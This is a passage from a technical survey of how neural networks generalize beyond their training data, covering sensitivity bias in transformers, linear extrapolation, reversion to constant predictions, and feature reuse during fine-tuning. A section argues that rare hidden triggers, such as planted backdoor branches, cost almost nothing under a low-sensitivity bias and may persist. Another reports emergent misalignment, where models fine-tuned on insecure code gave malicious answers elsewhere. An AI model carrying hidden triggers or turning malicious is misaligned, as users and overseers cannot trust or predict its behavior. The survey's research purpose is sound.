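The least sensitive interpolator is closer to the measurement than the min-degree prediction only for the two-input product. On the circular rule it is far off, while the min-degree prediction is almost exact. Minimum sensitivity therefore predicts a transformer's exact outputs poorly. The published work on this view claims only that transformers tend toward low sensitivity compared with other architectures or with functions chosen at random.

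### Transformers against LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested that claim by comparing transformers with LSTMs, older networks that read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. They divided average sensitivity by string length, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. For a function chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions, this probability is close to 1/2.

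The paper first measured the sensitivity of untrained networks with random weights, mostly on 20-bit strings. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers clustered at very low sensitivity, and the LSTMs did so much less. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The paper proves no theorem about these measurements.

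The transformers and LSTMs were trained on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. These labels follow no rule, so the networks' outputs on the other trillion or so strings depend entirely on the architecture and the training procedure. Both kinds of network became more sensitive during training, but when they had fitted every label, the transformers were much less sensitive than the LSTMs.

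A Bayesian argument connects the two sets of results. If training amounted to drawing random weights repeatedly until they fit the data, the probability of ending with a given function that fits the data would be proportional to its probability at initialization. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a finding by Mingard and colleagues that gradient descent roughly behaves this way for a range of architectures and datasets. To the extent that it does, a bias in networks with random weights carries over to trained ones.

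The bias helps on some tasks and hurts on others. When the label was the parity of 4 positions out of 40, transformers learned the rule from 30,000 examples, while LSTMs fitted the training data but scored near chance on new strings. Transformers also recovered this rule when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. But they struggled to learn the parity of all 40 positions, which LSTMs learned easily.

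Bhattamishra and colleagues do not regard low sensitivity as a direct explanation of these successes. They also report two results that go against their hypothesis. Transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well on similar tasks with strings of varying length, and the trained transformers were not consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs on two sentiment classification datasets. The sentiment result matters more here because those datasets were the only natural text in the comparison.

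### Why sensitive functions are fragile

Hahn and Rofin attribute the bias to how a transformer combines its inputs. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, so in a string of n symbols, one symbol typically contributes about 1/n of the result. For parity, changing any one symbol must reverse the output, so a later step has to magnify that small contribution. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which magnifies small differences when the spread is very small. But the weights must then keep the spread close to zero, and almost any small change to the weights will undo that.

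A function that depends on only a few positions avoids the problem, because attention can concentrate on those positions instead of averaging over all of them.

The theorem expresses this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in output after a small random change to the weights. For a transformer with outputs of ±1, in the limit of long inputs,

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n − a term that shrinks exponentially with the model's width

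The bound holds however small the change to the weights, provided the inputs are long enough. For parity the ratio is 1, so even a tiny change ruins the function on long strings. For majority the ratio is about 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

This theorem describes how the loss depends on the weights, but not which weights training finds. A step in its proof shows that highly sensitive transformers occupy little of the weight space, which is consistent with the measurements on random weights. Applying the theorem to trained networks requires assuming that gradient descent tends to find flat minima, where small weight changes barely affect the loss. The theorem also covers only encoders, which have no causal mask.

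Hahn and Rofin's experiments support the connection at lengths far too short for the theorem to apply. They trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The trained transformers were less sensitive over all 1,024 strings than the true functions, and the difference grew as the training set shrank. They then trained new transformers on complete tables of outputs, some from the true functions and some from the functions the first transformers had extrapolated. The transformers trained on the extrapolated functions reached flatter minima.

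The bias applies to what a transformer computes in a single pass. If the transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments with these intermediate steps, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

### How much of the weight space a function occupies

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (June 2026), Kövér, Butoi and colleagues prove a theorem that deals directly with random weights. They count how many strings have each level of sensitivity instead of taking the average. Their results depend on a small constant that developers add inside layer normalization to prevent division by zero.

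If the constant is positive, normalization can magnify a difference only up to a fixed limit. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with bounded weights then cannot compute any function except a constant on sufficiently long strings, if its outputs must stay a fixed distance from the decision threshold. If the constant is zero, they prove that a transformer with random weights has, with probability 1, at least

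N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero among the strings of length N, for every sufficiently large N. Here D is the model's width and L its number of layers. Functions with fewer such strings occupy zero volume in the weight space.

Parity is one of them, since flipping any bit of any string changes the output. The function that copies the first bit is another. Its average sensitivity is only 1, but flipping the first bit changes the output on every string, so no string has sensitivity zero. Yet when Kövér and colleagues trained transformers to copy the first bit of 100-bit strings, every model learned the task perfectly.

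The theorem and the experiment are consistent because the theorem applies only to very long strings. For LLaMa 7B, which Hahn and Rofin list as having a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the exponent is about 59. The bound would exceed the total number of binary strings for every practical length below about 535, so it cannot hold at those lengths.

At ordinary input lengths, the experiments are more informative than the theorem. In randomly initialized transformers, most 100-bit strings had sensitivity at or near zero, far more than the theorem requires. Trained models learned majority perfectly but failed to reach the right sensitivities for parity. Kövér and colleagues conclude that the bias persists through training. They support this with the same Bayesian reasoning as Bhattamishra and colleagues, but acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference.

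### A rare trigger costs almost nothing

If transformers favor low sensitivity, one might expect them to avoid hidden conditional branches. A simple model of such a branch is a function that outputs −1 when k particular bits of the input string match one exact pattern, and +1 otherwise.

A share 1/2^k of all strings match the pattern, and each has sensitivity k, because changing any of the k bits breaks the match. A share k/2^k are one change away from a match, and each has sensitivity 1. All other strings have sensitivity 0. The average sensitivity is therefore

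k/2^k + k/2^k = k/2^(k−1)

For k = 10 this is 10/512, or about 0.02. For k = 20 it is about 0.00004, so longer triggers add less. The degree of the function, by contrast, is k, because its expansion contains the product of all k bits, with a coefficient of size 1/2^(k−1). That coefficient is tiny, but in the degree profile any nonzero entry at degree 10 outweighs all entries at lower degrees.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity | Degree | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
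|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Copy of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Majority of three bits | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| Parity of ten bits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Ten-bit trigger | 0.02 | 10 | 10 | 98.9% |

By average sensitivity, the trigger is nearly as simple as a constant. By degree, it is as complex as the parity of ten bits.

Neither theorem about sensitivity excludes such a branch. As strings get longer, the trigger's average sensitivity divided by n goes to zero, so Hahn and Rofin's bound on sharpness does not constrain the trigger. At long lengths, the trigger also has far more strings of sensitivity zero than Kövér and colleagues' bound requires. Triggers may still be hard for transformers to learn, because Kövér and colleagues leave open whether having many such strings is enough. Their result for a positive normalization constant does exclude triggers on extremely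 long strings, but it also excludes every other non-constant function, including majority.

Triggers made of words are rarer still. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an exact three-token phrase appears at a given position in one of every 125 trillion random strings. Real text is not random, but a phrase chosen as a secret trigger would probably be rare in it too.

A bias toward low sensitivity also does not cause a network to develop a trigger on its own. If the pattern never occurs in training and every label is +1, the constant function fits the data and has the lowest possible average sensitivity and degree. The calculation matters when something else has already created the branch, such as an earlier training stage or deliberately planted examples. A bias toward low average sensitivity then gives almost no reason to expect the branch to disappear. A bias toward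 low degree gives more reason, but the theorems behind it describe networks that start from small or zero weights, and they do not establish that later training removes an existing branch.

### Noisy inputs and the wrong simple function

The bias can lead a transformer to the wrong function even when the data contain evidence for the right one. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each bit with probability p before showing the string to the network. They asked whether a network trained on these noisy strings would learn the rule for clean ones.

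Noise usually makes the best predictor less sensitive than the true rule. Peters and colleagues derive a formula for the best predictor's average sensitivity when the true rule is a random function of many bits. This sensitivity falls from half the number of bits without noise to about 43% of that number at p = 0.1 and about 30% at p = 0.25. In 3,200 experiments with random rules that depended on a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but generally failed to learn the clean rule. They did worse when the best noisy predictor was much less sensitive than the true rule.

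The less sensitive function also had the lower loss, so that pattern alone does not demonstrate a bias. Peters and colleagues therefore built a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive function predicted noisy data almost equally well. The transformers converged to the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a loss term that penalized low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true rule, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. LSTMs instead failed because they memorized the noisy training data.

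Sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits were exceptions. For these rules, the best predictor is the same with and without noise, and transformers learned them well. Tests that use only such rules would not reveal the problem.

Noise in the trigger bits can discourage a network from learning a rare trigger, while a preference for low average sensitivity alone barely does. Suppose clean strings are uniformly random, noise flips each bit independently with probability p, and a noisy string contains a ten-bit trigger pattern. The probability that the clean string also contained the pattern is (1 − p)^10, which falls below one half once p exceeds about 6.7%. Above that rate, the best prediction ignores the trigger, even if the training data contain many examples of it.

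### Simple by which measure?

Average sensitivity also leaves out differences between input tokens that matter in larger models. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how strongly each of 256 input tokens influenced the outputs of the language models GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa. Five to ten tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half. The first and last tokens had the most influence.

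Average sensitivity adds up these influences, so it does not show whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few tokens. Haris and colleagues instead propose noise stability, which measures how little the output changes when noise affects all inputs at once. It gives tighter limits on how much high-degree terms contribute. But it is also an average, so it would not reveal a rare trigger. Random bit flips at any noise level change the output of the ten-bit trigger function on at most 0.2% of strings.

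Image models show a similar disagreement between measures. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) smoothed the activation function in a CLIP model, which matches images with text. The change was meant to produce simpler functions. A standard measure based on output changes stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, but the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse image structure to its sensitivity to fine detail rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Chang and colleagues argue that output changes alone cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs.

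Sensitivity also does not distinguish between two procedures that compute the same function on the training data. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a programming language whose programs compile into transformer weights, and presents several programs for parity. One goes through the string position by position and flips a running result at each 1, which takes only 7 rules but about as many layers as the string has bits. Another counts all the 1s at once and checks whether the total is even, which takes 31 rules but only one layer.

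Both programs compute parity correctly on strings of up to 20 bits, so their sensitivity there is identical. If the rules that the training strings never use are removed, the position-by-position program still works on longer strings, but the counting program works only on those with no more 1s than the training strings had, because it has no rules for larger totals.

Shaw and colleagues trained several transformer variants on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. All of them behaved like the counting program: they handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more 1s than any seen in training. In this case, the trained behavior matched the program that needed the fewest layers, even though the other program had fewer rules.

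The researchers found a similar result on SCAN, a test that asks a model to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their program for SCAN generalizes perfectly but can need up to 512 layers. Trained transformers with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalized poorly, and adding layers did not help.

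## Third view: the network extends its last local rule or falls back to a constant

Degree and sensitivity are used to compare whole functions, mostly of discrete inputs. Inputs such as temperature or pixel brightness can also lie far outside the training range. Researchers have proposed that the network's output then continues in a straight line by default, or that it falls back to a constant.

### Straight lines beyond the data

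Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or rises linearly with its input, so a ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at bends where some unit switches on or off. A network with finitely many units has finitely many pieces, so any straight path through the input space eventually passes the last bend.

This alone does not reveal how far away the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a more precise result for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. This regime is an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and each training step is infinitely small. Training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts by weighting the training examples according to their similarity to the new input. Let v be a direction from the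 origin and t the distance traveled along it. As t grows,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h

for any further distance h, where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v at a distance of order 1/ε, so ten times the precision takes about ten times the distance.

In practice the network's output stops bending much sooner. Xu and colleagues trained networks of different depths and widths, with different learning rates, and fitted straight lines to their outputs outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

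Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, show the consequences for a network that learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. This line gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. More data from the same interval would not fix this. When the researchers trained a twelve-unit network on 150 points instead of 5, the error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places within the interval.

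The default depends on the activation function. A sigmoid unit flattens out at both ends, and a sigmoid network trained on the same task leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports more generally that, near the border of the training domain, sigmoid and tanh networks converge exponentially to a constant whose value depends heavily on the training data.

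GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, is less obvious. It multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A single unit therefore approaches x on the right and zero on the left, which might suggest that a GELU network grows on one side and flattens on the other. But a network usually contains units with input weights of both signs. The simplest pair adds up to

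xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1)

At x = 3 and x = −3, the sum is 2.99, almost exactly |x|, so it grows in both directions although each unit grows in only one.

Rocha and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network with 64 GELU units, 34 with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones. The slope of its output settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. In the other, every input weight ended up positive, so the output flattened on the left.

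### When the straight line is right

Linear continuation gives correct answers if the true rule is linear and the training data determine it. Xu and colleagues prove, again in the NTK regime, that a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear rule everywhere if it has enough training examples and they cover every direction from the origin.

A frozen input breaks that condition. If one input is always +1 in training, no example lies in any direction where that input is negative. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, networks made much larger errors on a linear rule than they did with full coverage. The theorem about straight lines still applies on the unseen side, but it does not give the slope there. The data also has no edge to continue from, since the frozen input never varied. Linear continuation therefore predicts what happens when inputs go further in a direction that training covered,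 and it leaves most of the network's behavior undetermined when a binary condition flips.

### Reversion to the best constant

The second default comes from experiments on larger inputs, mainly images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions approach the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction with the lowest average training loss among all predictions that ignore the input:

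f* = the constant f that minimizes the average of L(f, y_i) over the training labels y_i

Its value depends on the loss L, and the researchers tested three:

| Loss | What the network predicts | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | The frequency of each class in the training labels |
| Squared error | A number | The average training label |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A mean and a spread | The average label and the overall spread of the labels |

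The experiments used convolutional networks trained on seven image datasets and DistilBERT, a small transformer, trained on one dataset of Amazon reviews. The test inputs differed from the training data and included noisy or blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from patients in other countries, and reviews by different users.

To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The out-of-distribution score is the average probability the classifier assigns to a test example having come from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution, fairly consistently across the datasets and losses.

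With the Gaussian loss, the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, toward the overall spread of the labels. This helps to exclude the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs merely make all outputs smaller, because the predicted spread would then have shrunk.

The text result is weaker than the image results. To enlarge the shift in the Amazon data, the researchers kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident on examples they get wrong, even without any shift, and a less confident prediction is usually closer to the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues also point out a flaw in the score. A test set of one familiar kind of training example would score high because a classifier can easily tell it apart from the full mixture, even though the network would handle it well.

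### How the signal fades

Kang and colleagues attribute the reversion to how the network's layers process their inputs. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers called a representation, by a weight matrix and adds a list of constants called biases. After training, each matrix responds strongly to only a few directions in the space of possible representations, and the representations of training examples lie mostly along those directions.

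Suppose a layer responds only to the direction (0.6, 0.8). A training example with the representation (3, 4) has length 5 and points in that direction, so the layer passes on a signal of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. An unfamiliar input with the representation (5, 0) has the same length, but the layer passes on only 3. For (4, −3), it passes on nothing. If five successive layers each keep 60% of the signal, about 8% reaches the output.

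As the signal fades, the biases, which are the same for every input, account for more of the output. The researchers measured each step in a four-layer network for handwritten digits and a 20-layer network for small photographs. With more rotation or noise, a smaller share of each representation lay in the directions to which the next matrix responded, and the signal in the later layers shrank. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same fading on sketches and artistic renditions.

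Their theory supports the fading more firmly than it supports the value of the constant. For deep ReLU networks trained on a two-class problem, they prove that gradient descent favors weight matrices close to rank one, so each layer passes on only one direction. In a version with a final bias, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, which the theory does not guarantee.

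Falling back to a constant also produces cautious behavior only if the loss favors caution. Kang and colleagues gave a ten-class image model a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One version of the model predicted the reward for each option. If the classes are equally common, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is below the 0 for abstaining, so the best constant prediction favors abstaining. This version abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because it reverts to class frequencies, which include no option to abstain.

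### Inputs that do not revert

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which an attacker makes by changing an image slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. Adversarial images of digits were easier to tell apart from the training data than ordinary test images were, but the network's predictions on them were further from the optimal constant solution, and the signal inside the network grew instead of shrinking.

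The second exception occurred without an attacker, in a model that estimated age from photographs of faces. When the researchers blurred the images, the model's predictions moved toward the constant, as expected. But when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the signal grew and the model predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

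Both exceptions fit the proposed mechanism, but they weaken the prediction. Whether a network reverts to a constant depends on how strongly the input activates its learned features, not on how unfamiliar the input is to a separate classifier. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the particular input. A network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed versions of 0 through 5 and 8 fairly well, but 6, 7 and 9 poorly. Accuracy was higher for printed digits whose effect on the network's gradients resembled that of the training digits.

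### Which default applies

A toy version of the age model shows both defaults. Suppose the average age in training is 35 and the model has one learned feature, skin texture. The feature's signal s runs from −2 for very smooth skin to 2 for very rough skin, with an average of zero, and the model predicts

35 + 10s

Impulse noise might raise s, a familiar feature, to an extreme value of 8, and the model would extend its straight line to predict an age of 115. An unfamiliar kind of image might instead start with a signal of 2, which falls to 0.16 after five layers that each keep 60% of it. The model then predicts 37, close to the training average. The same weights produce both answers, so whether a network extrapolates linearly or reverts to a constant depends on the input as well as the network.

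Most modern networks also contain normalization layers, which change the first case. A simplified normalization divides the pair (s, 1), where 1 stands for a bias, by its length. A model that reads its answer from the result could predict

35 + 22.4 × s/√(1 + s²)

| Image | Signal s | Prediction without normalization | Prediction with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rough skin, as in training | 2 | 55 | 55 |
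| Impulse noise | 8 | 115 | 57 |
| Unfamiliar image with a weak signal | 0.16 | 37 | 38 |

As s increases, the normalized model's output levels off at 57.4, without exceeding it or reverting to 35. The limit depends on the direction in which the input moves, so with a large negative s the output would level off at 12.6.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single normalization layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network in the NTK regime keeps the average output, over random initializations, bounded for every finite training dataset. Without layer normalization, some datasets make that average grow without limit. The difference arises because the measure of similarity used in kernel regression grows with the size of the input in an ordinary network but has an upper limit in a normalized one. The guarantee depends on the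 training process as well as the architecture, because Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weight settings fit the data equally well but produce unbounded outputs.

In experiments on sine, linear and quadratic rules, small ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalized versions quickly leveled off. Leveling off hurts when the true trend continues, as it does for a linear rule, but it can help in other cases. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in training. The normalized networks explained about 50% of the variation and the ordinary network 31%, although the two had performed almost equally well on proteins like those in training.

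A constant output far from the data therefore does not establish reversion. If the training points are evenly spread between −3 and 3, the optimal constant solution for squared error is 3, the average of x² over that range. The sigmoid network trained on x² leveled off near 20 and 23 instead.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two defaults by saying that linear divergence occurs only in networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization. They attribute reversion to a constant to bounded outputs, normalization and high-dimensional inputs. Normalization cannot be essential, because Kang and colleagues saw the same fading signal in networks with batch normalization, layer normalization and no normalization. The number of input dimensions probably matters more. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that in very high dimensions the similarity between inputs is nearly constant unless the inputs are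 very large, which would make the prediction nearly constant too. In a model with one input, by contrast, the only way to move away from the data is to make that input more extreme.

### Does correct extrapolation require the exact rule?

Both defaults usually give wrong answers. Rocha and colleagues argue from this that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. Structural equivalence means that the parts and operations of the model map onto those of the mechanism, so that the two agree on every valid input by construction. A model that only fits the mechanism closely over the training range does not meet this condition, which they call exactness at inference.

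The best evidence for this view comes from cases where networks succeed. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates |x| with almost no error, because both the network and |x| are piecewise linear. According to Rocha and colleagues, to extrapolate correctly, the network must be able to represent the rule exactly, and the training data must determine which representable rule is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if training covers only three of them, the network will not produce the other forty-seven.

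Earlier work by Xu and colleagues on shortest paths in graphs fits this account. A standard algorithm computes the distance to a point by adding each neighbor's distance to the length of the connecting edge, then taking the minimum. When the researchers built the minimum into the architecture, the trained part of the network only had to learn addition, which is linear. This network extrapolated much better to new graphs than one that summed over neighbors.

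The claim is close to a definition if it concerns perfect agreement at any distance, since a model that matches a rule on every input computes that rule. It is too strong as a claim about useful accuracy, because the normalized protein models predicted unfamiliar proteins moderately well without containing the laws of protein structure. Rocha and colleagues themselves accept that a network that levels off can stay close to a rule that also levels off. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) treats accuracy outside the data as a matter of degree and derives error bounds for models that extrapolate from one phase of a physical system into another. Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion is not a theorem and list results that would refute it. One is a fitted model that agrees exactly with a rule that is not piecewise linear, even on test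 inputs chosen to expose errors. A model with small errors would not refute it, which limits what the criterion can predict about practical systems.

A network that can represent the rule may still fail to learn it if gradient descent cannot find it. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, studied the "snake" activation, x + sin²(ax), which other researchers had designed for repeating signals. They trained a network with a single snake unit to learn the snake function with a = 1, starting a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a minority of runs found the correct value, and the others settled at nearby values where small changes no longer reduced the loss.

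As with the frozen bit, the data cannot determine a rule without some prior preference. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of a degree-13 polynomial that matches the sine function to within 0.00003 between −π and π. At 4π, the polynomial exceeds 14,000, while sine is zero.

Rocha and colleagues' demonstration depends on such a preference. They used the rule sin(x² + y²), with training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at 2.2 to 4. Because sine repeats, 56.3% of the test points have the same value as some point in the training range. A program that searched through formulas recovered the rule and was correct on those points to within rounding error. A group of six neural networks failed on them about as badly as on the remaining test points. But the program's list of allowed operations included sine. When the researchers removed sine,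 the program returned a wrong formula, although its poor fit to the training data revealed the error.

The first two views mostly concern inputs of ±1, where the criterion is of little use. A large enough ReLU network can exactly represent any function of a fixed number of such inputs, including every interpolator in the frozen-bit problem. So although exactness is necessary for the network to be right, it doesn't predict which interpolator the network will learn.

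### Do language models fall back to a constant?

A language model learns to predict the next token, usually with cross-entropy loss, so its optimal constant solution is the unigram distribution, the frequency of each token in the training text. The model's last matrix converts its internal state into a score for every token. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families and found that, in each model, one direction of the internal state produced scores that closely reproduced the token frequencies. The direction was absent before training and appeared within the first few thousand steps.

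The size of the state's component along this direction, λ, measures how much a prediction relies on token frequencies:

probability of a token ∝ (its training frequency)^λ × (its support from the context)

Suppose a comma is 1,000 times as frequent as the word "invited". The frequency term favors the comma by a factor of 1,000 at λ = 1 and by a factor of 2 at λ = 0.1. It favors neither at λ = 0, and it favors "invited" by a factor of 2 at λ = −0.1.

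Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context accumulated. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens. When they switched to a different article partway through, λ jumped and then fell again. So language models move toward the optimal constant solution when the context helps little. Part of this is ordinary learned behavior, since training text also contains openings and vague passages where token frequencies are a sensible guide, though shuffled text is closer to an unseen condition.

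The tendency is weaker in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ became slightly negative once there was enough context. Most models with further training in reasoning or mathematics relied less on token frequencies than their base versions did. The component also affects answers. In a 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved 87.7% of school mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues multiplied the component by 0.65 and reduced errors by 14.3%. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two.

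Fine-tuning can change the constant a network falls back to. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions, meaning those outside the model's knowledge, were evenly split among A, B, C and D. In another, they were half B and half C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's answers came to the split for unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The answers to familiar questions were evenly distributed in both versions, so the fallback did not come from the fine-tuning data as a whole.

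One proposed explanation is that the model knows nothing that would let fine-tuning connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, but it can still lower the loss by learning the best blind guess for such questions. When researchers labeled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model's answers did not depend on familiarity.

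Reinforcement learning gave similar results. With a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was −3, and abstained when it was 0. In this setting the developer can choose the fallback if the fine-tuning data include questions the model cannot answer.

Even so, language models do not reliably sound uncertain when they are guessing. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models trained only to predict text. English models used expressions of uncertainty in about 4% of answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions, and a model trained on classical Chinese used them less often on unfamiliar ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. They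 also attempted 471 answers to prompts that lacked information needed to identify what the question was about, and only 27 of those answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

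## Fourth view: the network reuses features it has already learned

A language model already represents many properties of text before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. For example, it may represent whether a passage is about medicine or asks for advice. Each of these features usually corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. On the fourth view, fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly these features affect the output, so the model's behavior under an unseen condition depends on which features training strengthened and whether the condition activates them.

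Researchers have studied this view mostly through emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The training data did not require this, since a model could have learned to write insecure code without changing its other behavior.

### One training step, two inputs

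For example, a model might have two features, one for health topics and one for requests for advice. An input's representation lists how active each feature is. The model multiplies each activity by a weight and adds the results to get a score for how harmful its answer will be. This score is the dot product of the weights and the representation.

Suppose fine-tuning uses a single input with the representation h_A. If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent adds (step size × error × h_A) to the weights, where the error is the target minus the current score. The score on any other input, h_B, therefore changes by

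step size × error × (h_A · h_B)

In this example, the training input (1, 2) represents a medical question that asks for advice, and its target score is 1. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1. The first step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2), which raises the score on the training input to 0.5 and the score on (0, 2), a financial question that asks for advice, to 0.4. Training converges to the weights (0.2, 0.4).

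| Input | Representation | Dot product with training input | Score with weights (0.2, 0.4) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice question (trained) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial advice question | (0, 2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Medical fact question | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Request for a poem | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights (1, 0) also fit the training input exactly, and they don't change the output on the financial question. But their squares sum to 1, compared with 0.2 for the weights that gradient descent finds. The advice feature is more active than the health feature on the training input, so using it takes a smaller change in the weights.

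In a full network, the gradients of the two outputs take the place of the two representations. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives the corresponding one-step formula for language models and proves that the influence is symmetric, as a dot product is. The formula covers only one small step, but it is informative about a whole training run if the similarities between gradients stay about the same. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that they remain relatively stable.

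### Why small edits spread

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fine-tuning spillover" for unexpected changes elsewhere in a model's behavior after fine-tuning on a few examples. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mild case in a commercial product. While training a "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave high rewards for metaphors with creatures, and mentions of goblins then spread through its models' answers.

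Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on spillover. Leaving out constant factors, and with outputs on their ordinary scale, it is

average squared change elsewhere ≥ (γ × r / σ)²

Here r is the model's initial error on the fine-tuning examples, and σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can change the model's outputs on those examples. The overlap, γ, is the smallest typical effect on the other inputs that a weight change of length 1 can have when it is a combination of the fine-tuning examples' gradients.

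The toy model has only one such direction, along (1, 2). A move of length 1 in that direction changes the financial score by 1.79 and the training score by 2.24. With an initial error of 1, the bound is (1.79/2.24)², or 0.64, which is exactly the square of the 0.8 in the table.

The theorem covers squared loss and assumes the network is smooth and fine-tuning moves its weights only slightly. It weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect elsewhere, and more examples add directions.

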